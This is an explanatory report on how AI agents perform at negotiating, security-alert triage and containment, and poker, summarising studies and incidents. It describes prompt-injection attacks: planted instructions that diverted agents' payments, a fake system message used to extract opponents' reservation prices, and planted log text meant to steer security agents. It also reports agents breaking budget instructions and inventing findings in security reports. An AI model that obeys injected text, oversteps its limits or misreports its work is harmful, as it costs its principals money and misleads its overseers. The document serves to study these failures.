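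Buyers running on Qwen2.5-7B exceeded their budgets in 12% of negotiations, and those on GPT-3.5 in 6%. Even o3, the best negotiator overall, did so in 3%. As a seller, Qwen2.5-7B accepted a price below cost 8% of the time, and o3 less than 1%. Some weaker buyers also kept pressing for a discount until the rounds ran out, even though the seller had named a final price.

Buyer agents also bargained poorly when they had generous budgets. Some sellers asked early on how much the buyer could spend. Many buyer agents answered, despite an instruction not to reveal their budget unless necessary, and some then agreed to pay more than the list price. Even agents that did not reveal their budget bargained less when they had more to spend. Average discounts varied by almost 9 percentage points depending on the budget.

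A principal could respond by giving the agent a lower budget than the true one, but this can lose good deals. If the car buyer who would pay $10,000 tells the agent to stop at $9,000, the agent will walk away from a seller who needs $9,500.

All nine models are now old, and stronger models break simple limits much less often. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which the buyer knew how much demand to expect and the seller did not. In their main comparison, the weakest group of models, which included GPT-4o-mini, accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the flagships (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max). Software can catch many of the remaining errors by checking a contract's profit before the agent signs it.

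The flagships also found better contracts, capturing 99% of the possible gain, compared with 91% for the weakest group. But they took longer, averaging 3.25 rounds when theory predicts 1.25. When the researchers reduced the gain for each extra round, all three groups kept only about two-thirds of the possible gain. Real agents exchange offers in seconds, so the delay matters mainly when a person has to review each offer or the opportunity is about to disappear.

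### First offers and planted instructions

A buyer can often protect itself from a bad offer by seeking a second offer, but agents don't always do this. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors. The agents could search, question the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A purchase had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements.

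When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Going from 3 results to 100 cut customers' total benefit by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

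They also tended to take the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never choosing the third. Suppose offers for the same meal are spread evenly between $8 and $12. On average, the first offer will cost $10 and the cheapest of three will cost $9. If customers' agents ignore the second and third offers, a restaurant gains more by replying quickly than by cutting its price.

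Some of the simulated businesses cheated by inventing awards and reviews, spreading false warnings about rivals, or using prompt injection, which means planting instructions for an agent in text it will read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the business that had planted the instructions.

Prompt injection can also reveal a reservation price. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited 278 people to write instructions for negotiating agents. The 451 agents bargained over furniture, a rental contract and a job offer in 180,098 negotiations. One agent, Inject+Voss, sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their final one. According to MIT Sloan, the message promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answers.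 Inject+Voss then used those answers to bargain, and claimed more value than any other agent.

This competition took place in February 2025, and the manipulation tests in the simulated market also used 2025 models. Current models may resist these particular tricks. But a negotiating agent has to read what its opponent writes, so a scaffold can't remove the risk of manipulation by blocking outside text.

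### Does it pay to be tough?

In the competition described in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, agents with friendly, sympathetic instructions did better overall because they reached more deals. Assertive agents got better terms when they did reach a deal. Many entrants had expected ruthless agents to win, according to Walsh.

In the car example, a tough seller's agent can get more from each deal than a friendlier one and still earn less on average. Suppose the tough agent gets $1,200 of the $2,000 gain when it closes a deal, but closes only 60% of the time, so it earns $720 on average. A friendlier agent that gets $900 and closes 90% of the time earns $810.

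The competition didn't assign warmth at random, so warm instructions may also have been better in other ways. The overall winner had instructions to prepare for each negotiation by working out its priorities, its walkaway point and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and still claimed more value than over 90% of its rivals.

Friendliness is also less useful when the other side has very poor alternatives. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that such a party may keep negotiating even if its opponent is cold.

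### Do people notice when they have the weaker agent?

The best evidence on this comes from a market with real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them for a week in December 2025. Each person had a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to trade and at what prices. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

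The company secretly ran three more copies of the market alongside the real one. In two of the four, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest. Because the same items appeared in every market, the researchers could see how the model affected the price.

Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These gaps were about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. In one case, the same buyer and seller traded the same broken bicycle for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

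The people with Haiku mostly didn't notice their losses. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

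A bad purchase can be easier to spot than a bad price. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agent had information about his tastes from the interview, but apparently not about what he owned.

Asking an agent to be aggressive didn't make up for a weaker model, since it didn't significantly improve prices or the chances of selling. Anthropic was testing its own models on its staff, in a friendly market where most items cost less than a restaurant meal. Companies bargaining over large contracts would have much more reason to exploit a weak opponent.

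### Wider access or a transfer of money?

This evidence could mean that agents let more people and firms bargain. Walmart can use them to negotiate contracts too small to justify an employee's time. In the office market, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. Agents also seem to be reasonable substitutes for people at finding worthwhile trades. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), a Google DeepMind study with 216 human players, people and language models achieved similar total gains within their own groups.

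The other interpretation is that negotiations between agents shift money to whoever has the better model. Zhu and colleagues measured this by replacing one of two DeepSeek-R1 agents with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. The products included houses, which raised the average sale to over $1 million, so these percentages are weak evidence about cheap goods, although the direction of the effect matches the office market.

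Both readings can apply to a single sale. If the broken bicycle would otherwise have stayed in the garage, its owner gains from selling it through Haiku at $38, despite missing out on another $27. If the owner would have sold it anyway, using the weaker agent may have cost them money. The case for using agents is therefore strongest where nobody would otherwise have negotiated, as with Walmart's smallest contracts.

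Buying the most capable model isn't a reliable defence either. When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different companies, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain as a seller, even though it was nearly as good as the others at finding efficient contracts. The settings mattered more than the choice of model. Differences in how heavily the instructions penalised each side for delay accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how agents split the gain.

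A company with thousands of contracts can try several models and settings on similar deals and compare the prices, but someone selling one bicycle sees only the price their agent got.

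## How well do agents investigate and contain cyberattacks?

Unlike an agent in a negotiation, where the other party is known, a security agent first has to determine whether there is an intruder, using records of almost entirely harmless activity.

Organisations give this job to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors their computers and accounts. Hubbard, writing for the training organisation SANS, divides the work into collecting data, detecting threats, triaging alerts, investigating and responding. For the server that sends data to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning, the stages look like this:

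1. Sensors record logins, programs and network traffic, and send the logs to a central database.
2. A detection rule matches the transfer and raises an alert.
3. An analyst triages the alert, which means closing it as harmless or escalating it.
4. If the analyst escalates it, a more experienced colleague investigates who logged in, which program sent the data and whether other machines contacted the same address.
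5. If there is an intruder, the team contains the attack by isolating the server, disabling a stolen account or blocking the address.

Few alerts lead to containment, because harmless activity such as a nightly backup can trigger the same rule as data theft. Someone still has to check each alert, and SANS calculates that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts to spend ten minutes on each. Most companies have far fewer analysts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a survey in which two-thirds of security operations centre (SOC) teams could not keep up, and adds that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated.

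### Which steps have SOCs delegated?

AI is now common in security operations centres (SOCs), but mostly as an assistant. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, though only 36% have made them a defined part of their SOC's work. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers 536 people whose organisations used AI or planned to. The most common use was investigating incidents (47%), and 39% used AI for automated incident response. Only 7% of those already using AI described it as fully autonomous. About two-thirds said AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year.

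"Automated incident response" can mean anything from opening a ticket to disabling an account. In its survey *Cybersecurity Operations*, Darktrace asked security professionals more directly about AI's permission to act. Of those surveyed, 14% let AI take some corrective actions independently, 70% required a person's approval, and 13% let AI only make recommendations. Darktrace sells AI security products and has no reason to understate how far its customers trust AI, so the 14% is unlikely to be much too low.

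Some SOCs let the agent investigate attacks but not contain them. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months in a university SOC and built an agent that reads an alert, searches the logs, identifies the device's owner and drafts a report. The agent cannot change anything on the network, and an analyst decides how to close each case.

Delegation has gone further in dismissing harmless reports. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes how Microsoft's agent for triaging suspicious emails closes the ones it judges harmless without an analyst reading them. If the agent is wrong, the attack continues and nobody is looking for it. Closing a report still seems safer than isolating a server because it has no visible effect.

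### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a security operations center receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 come from real attacks. An agent flags 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. That gives 9.5 true flags and about 200 false ones, so fewer than one flag in twenty is real, even though the agent judges 98% of all alerts correctly.

Most of the flags are false because attacks are rare. In Bono's sample of emails that employees had reported, about 12% were malicious. At that rate, an agent with the same error rates would produce 113 true flags and 18 false ones per 1,000 emails, so 86% of its flags would be true.

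Suppose the agent is allowed to isolate a server whenever it flags an alert. With the figures from the first section, each correct isolation saves $90,000 and each mistaken one costs $10,000. Each day, the agent would save $855,000 but cause about $2 million of disruption. It loses money because only 4.5% of its flags are real, which is below the 10% action threshold. To break even, it would have to cut its false flags from 2% of harmless alerts to less than 0.9%.

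Investigation helps because it is a second test. If it confirms 95% of the real attacks but only 10% of the false alarms, about 9 real cases and 20 false ones remain. Isolating all of them would now save more than $600,000 a day. This optimistically assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. An administrator's unusual late-night login, for example, may look like an attack to the investigator for the same reason that it triggered the alert.

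Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a security agent. An agent that closed all 10,000 alerts unread would be right 99.9% of the time. Recall (the share of real attacks the agent finds) and precision (the share of the attacks it reports that are real) are more useful measures.

### Can agents follow an attack through the logs?

Early benchmarks tested parts of an investigation. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a database with 57 tables of security logs and includes 7,542 questions about attacks recorded in it. Each question starts from one piece of evidence, and the answer is another piece connected to it, often through several steps. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests whether models can interpret reports on what a malicious program did in a test environment and draw conclusions from threat-intelligence reports. Neither benchmark requires the AI to decide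 whether there is something to find or what to ask about it.

Newer benchmarks leave more of the investigation to the agent. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models unverified leads in 370 cases and varied which logs the organisation had collected and kept. They counted only the attack steps that the available logs could prove. On average, the agents retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of these steps, but the records cited in their reports would let an analyst confirm only 25%.

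The most recent test, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues' *LEGION* (2026), hides 74 kinds of attack in the logs of simulated companies with thousands of employees. The logs also contain harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as logins from abroad by travelling employees. Agents of five designs found 82% to 88% of the addresses, domains and other identifiers that belonged to the attack, but 28% to 39% of the identifiers they reported were unrelated to it. When the number of logged events tripled, the share of correct identifiers in one agent's reports fell only from 69% to 65%, so the volume of data was not the main problem.

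The two sets of results differ partly because listing an attacker's address is easier than proving each step of the attack. LEGION also comes from researchers at a security company. More importantly, every case in LEGION contains an attack, so high recall on it does not show that an agent can recognise an attack among thousands of harmless alerts.

### Closing a real attack as harmless

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested how agents decide whether to close a security alert or escalate it to an analyst. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a network under attack and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. The agents could search the surrounding logs before deciding on each alert.

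GPT-4.1 closed at least 40% of the attack alerts in each of the five common agent designs tested, and 70% in the worst. The best design was also the simplest and cheapest, a single pass with up to three searches. Designs that used longer investigations, majority votes or self-review did worse.

Many of the errors followed a search that returned nothing. An agent that searched step by step closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean that nothing happened or that the agent searched the wrong hour or machine. None of the five designs checked which was true. Four of them also retrieved fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though closing it ends the investigation.

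Asking the agent to review its own decisions led to more wrong ones. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Another corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. The agents mostly reinterpreted evidence they already had instead of looking for more.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that splits the work among three agents. One investigates and commits to a conclusion, a second challenges that conclusion without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides or sends the case back for more evidence. The system can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or has completed a sufficiently complete search. With the same model, it closed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

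This is strong evidence that the scaffold matters, though the exact figure may overstate the system's performance. The researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from noisy scans of websites. Attacks were also common in this sample. The system wrongly escalated about 1% of harmless alerts, so on the 10,000-alert day it would pass on about 10 real attacks and 110 false alarms. A small team could read those 120 cases, but automatically isolating a server for each one would still lose money because only 8% are real attacks.

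### Building a false story

Missing records can also lead an agent to report an attack that didn't happen. In the university SOC, an alert flagged a Windows computer for contacting a website that shows visitors their own IP address. Some malware contacts such sites, and the alert linked to one such sample as background. The agent reported the sample as if it were on the computer, although it had noted in its draft that the logs contained no matching program.

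In another case, the agent listed a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address came from. When the agent called a tool incorrectly, the tool returned a visible error, but the invented address looked just like a real finding. Banstola and colleagues recorded one such fabrication in 108 tickets.

A wrong detail matters more early in an investigation. If an agent decides that an innocent address belongs to the attacker, it will search for that address next, and it may list every machine that contacted the address as a victim. Amouyal and colleagues argue that this is why a bad report rarely has a single identifiable mistake.

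### Do analysts do better with an agent?

The best controlled evidence comes from Microsoft's test of its own phishing agent. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups to sort emails. One group worked without the agent, another saw its verdicts and reasons, and the third worked through a queue without knowing that the agent had sorted it.

Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that the agent closes harmless emails by itself and makes no mistakes (it made none on the 93 emails in the study). For an agent with 80% precision and recall, and a queue with 20% malicious emails, the gain was 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from analysts not having to read emails the agent had judged harmless.

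To test how analysts handled the agent's mistakes, Bono gave some emails a false verdict. Analysts trusted the agent too much when it wrongly called a malicious email harmless. They missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. Analysts with the agent were not significantly worse at rejecting false alarms.

When analysts read the emails that the agent had judged harmless, they caught 54% of the malicious ones. One in 20 of the agent's harmless verdicts in the experiment was wrong, so an analyst would find one extra malicious email for every 37 read, which takes about half an hour at the average pace. Bono concludes that this review has little benefit, but it could be worthwhile for the finance department's inbox, where one successful phishing email can be very expensive.

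The form of AI assistance also affects how accurately people classify alerts. In *ContextBuddy* (2025), people classified 65.4% of alerts correctly on their own and 86.5% with one version of an AI assistant, but another version didn't improve their accuracy.

In the university study, analysts working on real tickets reused at least part of the agent's report in 91% of them but kept its verdict in only 67%. They deleted the action it recommended in 34 of the 108 tickets. Often the agent lacked local knowledge. It marked 40 tickets as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of alert, for a service that makes a computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students on this network often set up such connections, a base rate that was missing from the agent's data.

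Nobody independently checked who was right, and analysts chose which tickets to give the agent. The three analysts who used it most saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, based partly on their memory of how long tickets used to take. Analysts were reluctant at first and used the agent for 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks. After the researchers added screenshots of the pages behind each finding, which the model could not invent, use grew to 47.9% in the last four weeks.

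### Isolating the wrong machine

Mistaken containment can do as much damage as a small attack. For example, isolating a hospital's records server may stop data theft but also prevent doctors from seeing their patients' records. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes that agents justify each containment action by its effect on data security, system availability and the business.

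Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, measured how often agents contain the wrong thing. In each simulated incident, an attacker steals a password through a phishing email, moves to other machines and tries to copy data out. The agent has 15 steps in which to search logs, read emails, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Four models each handled 40 incidents:

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a mistaken containment | Containment actions taken after checking trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
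|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

When the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but about three in ten of their containment actions targeted innocent machines, accounts or domains. Waiting longer did not fully solve this, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the fewest mistakes but contained nothing in more than a third of the incidents, all of which involved a real attacker.

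Those models now have successors, and the test may have encouraged them to act, since the prompt listed every containment tool with examples. Still, the agents in this test acted too readily, while those in the triage experiment closed too many alerts that were real attacks. The models and instructions differed, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that a SOC can't assume that an agent that is cautious in triage will also be cautious when it can isolate machines.

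### Instructions hidden in the evidence

Like a negotiating agent, a security agent must read text that its opponent wrote. Phishing emails, file names and requests to a website can all end up in the logs, and an attacker can use any of them for prompt injection, as some businesses did in the simulated market. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to a failure to separate instructions from data. Both reach the model in the same prompt, so it can mistake a sentence in the evidence for an instruction.

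An attacker could hide by planting text for the agent to read, for instance by describing a transfer as an approved backup in a log entry. Barnes warns that planted text could also cause the agent to shut down healthy systems, which would let the attacker disrupt them without having to break into them.

In Barnes's incidents, planted text that crudely told the agent to ignore earlier instructions succeeded 0% to 7% of the time. Text that fitted the situation and resembled ordinary security information succeeded 15% to 25% of the time. Barnes counted a success whenever the agent used a tool on something, such as a domain, that only the planted text had mentioned.

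An agent with read-only access, like the university's, can't change anything on the network even if it follows a planted instruction. But the instruction can still lead it to the wrong verdict, which is enough for an attacker if the agent also closes alerts.

### Should an agent act before a person can?

The main argument for automatic containment is speed. SANS cites an estimate by the security company CrowdStrike that intruders take an average of 48 minutes to spread beyond the first machine, while traditional security operations centers often take hours or days to respond.

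Much of that time passes before anyone looks at the alert, and an agent can remove this delay even if it isn't allowed to contain anything. In the university SOC, two of the three most frequent users typically closed a ticket within ten minutes of giving it to the agent. If an agent starts investigating as soon as an alert arrives, an analyst on duty could often approve the isolation before an average intruder spreads. The case for letting the agent act without approval is stronger when nobody is on duty or the intruder is much faster than average.

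The threshold also depends on what the agent isolates. If wrongly disconnecting a laptop costs $500 and stopping an intruder there still saves $90,000, the threshold falls to 0.6%. Acting on every flag in the 10,000-alert example would then save about $755,000 a day. But it would also wrongly disconnect 200 employees every day, and a company of 2,000 people would probably switch the agent off within a week, so the agent still needs to investigate before it acts.

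*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system in which the agents' autonomy depends on the action. They search logs freely and can take reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, after a second agent has checked the reasoning. The most consequential actions wait until an analyst approves them with a click. The evidence supports this approach better than full autonomy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of the research, also finds too little support for letting AI make security-critical decisions alone.

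SOCs need to know their own agents' error rates to decide where the line should be, but few do. In Bromiley's survey, only 25% tracked the share of real threats their AI caught, and 17% tracked its false-positive rate. Missed attacks are much harder to count than false alarms, which someone eventually investigates or complains about. In the 10,000-alert example, the agent misses one real attack every two days, among nearly 20,000 correctly closed alerts. Analysts who rechecked 100 closed alerts a day would expect to find one missed attack in about 200 days. Staging harmless test attacks measures the miss rate sooner, because the team knows how many attacks the agent should have caught.

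## Why do agents lose track of the situation they are in?

Agents made some of the mistakes described so far even though they had the information they needed. Buyers' agents exceeded budgets that were in their instructions, and the university's security agent reported malware after noting that the logs contained no trace of it. These are failures of state tracking, which means keeping an accurate record of a situation as it changes. Poker is useful for studying them because the game software records every card and bet, so researchers can check what a model writes against that record.

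### Misread hands at PokerBattle.ai

In October 2025, nine models played no-limit Texas Hold'em against each other for five days in an online contest called PokerBattle.ai. In this game, players combine two private cards with up to five shared ones and can bet everything they have on the table. Each model started with $100,000 and played about 3,800 hands. Whenever a model had to act, the scaffold gave it its cards, the size of each player's stack, statistics on its opponents and the notes it had written about them. The organisers logged the reasoning behind every decision.

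OpenAI's o3 won the most at poker, $36,691, while Meta's Llama 4 lost its entire bankroll. Victoria Livschitz, a poker player who once founded a language-model lab, analysed the logs. Van der Hoeven reports in *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* that Livschitz found the best models played competently before the shared cards appeared, when good play mostly follows well-known guidelines. After that, some models misstated their own hand, the shared cards or the size of a bet, and then used the mistake to justify aggressive play. Many apparent bluffs were bets by models that thought their cards were better than they were.

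Livschitz considers 3,800 hands too few to determine which model plays best, but enough to reveal patterns like these. The correct cards were in the prompt at every decision, so missing data can't explain the errors.

### Can training or a solver fix this?

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, found that LLMs made factual mistakes, relied on rules of thumb where a professional would work out the odds, and acted against their own reasoning. GPT-4o made a factual mistake when it called a king and a ten weak and preferred to fold, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, but then raised.

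The researchers first tried to train the flaws away. They gave Qwen2.5-7B about 5,000 examples of good decisions with professional-style explanations, then trained it further with feedback from a solver, a program that calculates near-optimal play. In a separate attempt, they taught the same model to call a solver during the game. The solver returned a recommended action along with figures such as the odds of winning. Another model scored samples of the reasoning from 0 to 2, and each version played 100 games of a simplified Texas Hold'em against each of four conventional poker programs:

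| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Reasons from principles | Gets facts right | Acts on its reasoning | Average result (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.70 | −122 |
| Trained on expert play | 1.88 | 1.12 | 1.87 | −78 |
| Trained to call a solver | near 2 | near 2 | near 2 | +45 |

Training made the model reason much more like a professional, but it still got many facts wrong. A firm therefore can't rely on how expert an agent's explanation sounds to judge whether the agent has the facts right.

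The solver helped far more. Against the strongest of the four programs, the model with a solver lost only 5 chips in 100 games, which Dai and colleagues attribute to occasional errors in calling the tool. But the solver was choosing the actions, so this is mainly evidence that a model can hand a calculation to better software. If the model sends the solver the wrong cards, the solver returns a good action for a different hand. Poker also has fixed rules and a short list of legal moves, and nobody has a comparable solver for a supplier negotiation or a network intrusion.

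### Do newer models still misread the game?

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones play much better. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had models play 5,000 hands each against a specialist program that plays better than any human. After adjusting for luck, GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Folding every hand would have lost about 65. GPT-5.3, at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16, which would be $320 at PokerBattle.ai's stakes.

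Even GPT-5.3 misdescribed about 2% of its hands. It mostly confused suited cards (two of the same suit) with unsuited ones, usually from the start of a hand through to the end. This matters because two suited cards make a flush by the last shared card about 6% of the time, compared with about 2% for unsuited cards.

The card notation may partly explain why models mistake unsuited hands for suited ones. In all five published examples of this mistake, the second card was a spade. For example, the prompt showed the ace of hearts and six of spades as "Ah6s", where "s" means spades, and GPT-5.3 called the hand "A6s", where "s" is poker shorthand for suited. Notation can't be the whole explanation, since models also mistook suited hands for unsuited ones, but a clearer data format might prevent some of the errors.

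A slip in a written explanation doesn't prove that the model acted on it, which is one reason other researchers try to decode beliefs from a model's internal activity. Provost and colleagues think these slips explain some, but not all, of the gap between the models and the specialist program. The models also played too predictably.

Contests between models provide less evidence about this, because one model has to win even if they all play badly. This limitation applies to Kaggle's Game Arena, where Kelly announced a tournament of one-on-one matches for February 2026, and to Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), in which 17 models played 20,000 hands at tables of ten. GPT-5.2 came first in *Poker Agent*, but no model dominated, and the same model's winnings varied widely depending on the cards dealt.

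*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) also checked the facts in models' reasoning over 1,000 hands. Its factual accuracy score covers whether a model reads the hand correctly, calculates the odds correctly and avoids inventing cards. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the seven models, at 0.74 out of 1, but lost money. Claude Opus 4.6 won by far the most chips but did not lead on accuracy or any of the other eight skills measured. Reading the state correctly is evidently not enough to play well. All of these models have successors, which may read it better.

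### A model keeps no record of its own

A poker hand fits in a short prompt. Most delegated work doesn't, and the way agents store information creates further problems.

A language model doesn't learn from its work as a person does, because its weights stay the same from one call to the next. An agent's record of its situation therefore exists only in its context or in outside storage, such as a file or database. An agent that has just bought 100 shares doesn't remember the purchase as a human trader would, so it must find the line of text that mentions it and interpret that line again whenever it needs to know what it holds.

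Suppose the record shows that a trading agent bought 300 shares, sold 100, ordered another 200 and cancelled the rest of that order after 50 had gone through. The agent now holds 250 shares. If it overlooks the cancellation, it will conclude that it holds 400, even though every line in the record is correct.

Theory explains why some of this bookkeeping is hard. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass the whole prompt through a fixed number of layers. A longer prompt adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that the fixed number of layers limits what a transformer can compute before it writes its next word. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science holds, some kinds of state tracking are beyond that limit.

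Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and repeatedly swaps the cups. Where the ball goes with each swap depends on the earlier swaps, so a model with a fixed number of layers can't track the ball through arbitrarily many swaps. Adding up a list of deposits is easier because the model can combine the amounts in any order.

A model can get around the limit by writing out where the ball is after each swap. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so the calculation can grow as long as the task requires. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that enough written steps overcome the restriction. The theory therefore suggests that agents should keep a running record instead of working out the current state in one go, not that they must lose track. Keeping a record takes time and gives them more chances to write something down wrong. The theory also can't explain the poker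 slips, since a model can easily tell in one pass whether two cards share a suit.

### Uneven reading of long histories

A fact can be in a model's context and still have little effect on its answer. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it was near the beginning or end. When it was in the middle of a long stack, GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes did worse than with no documents.

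Newer models are much better at finding a single fact in a long text, but agents often have the harder job of finding several facts and working out which still apply. An instruction to stop buying from a supplier might be on page 3 of a long record and its withdrawal on page 90. An agent that finds only the instruction will follow it even though it no longer applies.

Keeping more history can therefore hurt as well as help. In a smaller experiment, Singla and colleagues started some poker sessions with each model's notes from an earlier tournament and others with a blank notebook. GPT-5.4's result was 115 chips per session better with the notes, while Kimi K2's was 109 worse and Claude Opus 4.6's was 43 worse. With only ten pairs of sessions per model, all three differences could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that Kimi relied too heavily on old notes and gave too little weight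 to its current opponents.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

A restart can drop facts from an agent's record, just as compaction can. This happened to Lobstar Wilde, an agent that traded cryptocurrency and posted on X.

*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* is a detailed account of the case by the agent's creator, pashpashpash, who gave the agent a wallet containing $50,000 in February 2026. Strangers then created a token in the agent's name and gave it about 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sent it to people who begged for money online. On February 22, a man asked for about $320 to treat his uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent him all 52.4 million of its tokens.

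Estimates of the loss vary. ForkLog and the agent's own post about the mistake both put it at about $250,000, while HodlFM put the tokens' market value at $441,788. But the market was too small to absorb so many tokens at that price, and according to SolanaFloor, the recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000.

pashpashpash traces the transfer to a restart earlier that day:

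1. The agent produced a tool name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed. The provider then rejected every request that included the conversation.
2. The scaffold, OpenClaw, normally prompts the agent to save important facts to a file before it summarises a long conversation. That never happened, because the session crashed before it was long enough to need a summary. Asking for a summary by hand failed too, since writing one required a call to the model.
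3. The creator started a new session. The files describing the agent's personality and tools survived, but its token holding had never been in a file.
4. The agent read its old logs and rediscovered its habit of tipping beggars. It did not recover the fact that it already owned millions of tokens.
5. It bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked its balance afterwards and took the whole 52 million to be the purchase.

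The balance was accurate and up to date, but the agent had lost track of how many tokens it held before the purchase, so it misinterpreted the new balance. At the market price, $300 would have bought about 36,000 tokens, and the balance was nearly 1,500 times that. Checking the balance before and after buying would have shown how many tokens the purchase added.

ChainCatcher relays another explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but got the decimal places wrong and sent 52,439,283. However, that was the agent's entire holding, which a decimal error would match only by coincidence. The creator's account explains the match. He could also read the agent's logs, and he partly blames his own outdated version of the software.

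Careful note-taking might not have saved the holding. The creator says the agent never wrote it down because it didn't seem worth recording, and a balance doesn't seem important until someone needs to compare it with another one.

### When the world changes before the agent acts

Even an agent that reads and remembers its situation correctly can be wrong by the time it acts, because the situation can change while it is deciding. Suppose a trading agent sees that it holds 500 shares and starts working out whether to sell. Meanwhile, a stop-loss order sells all 500. If the agent then sells 500 more and its account allows short selling, it owes 500 shares that it doesn't have and will lose money if the price rises. Similarly, many networks reassign addresses automatically, so an address that belonged to an infected laptop when a network defence agent checked it may belong to a healthy one by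 the time the agent blocks it.

More reasoning can reduce an agent's mistakes, but the situation can change while it reasons. In the test against the specialist program, GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 big blinds per 100 hands without reasoning and 17.8 at its highest reasoning setting. At that setting, it took 636 hours to play 5,000 hands, or nearly eight minutes per hand. The delay didn't affect its score because a poker game doesn't change while a player thinks, but in a live market the agent would have been acting on old prices.

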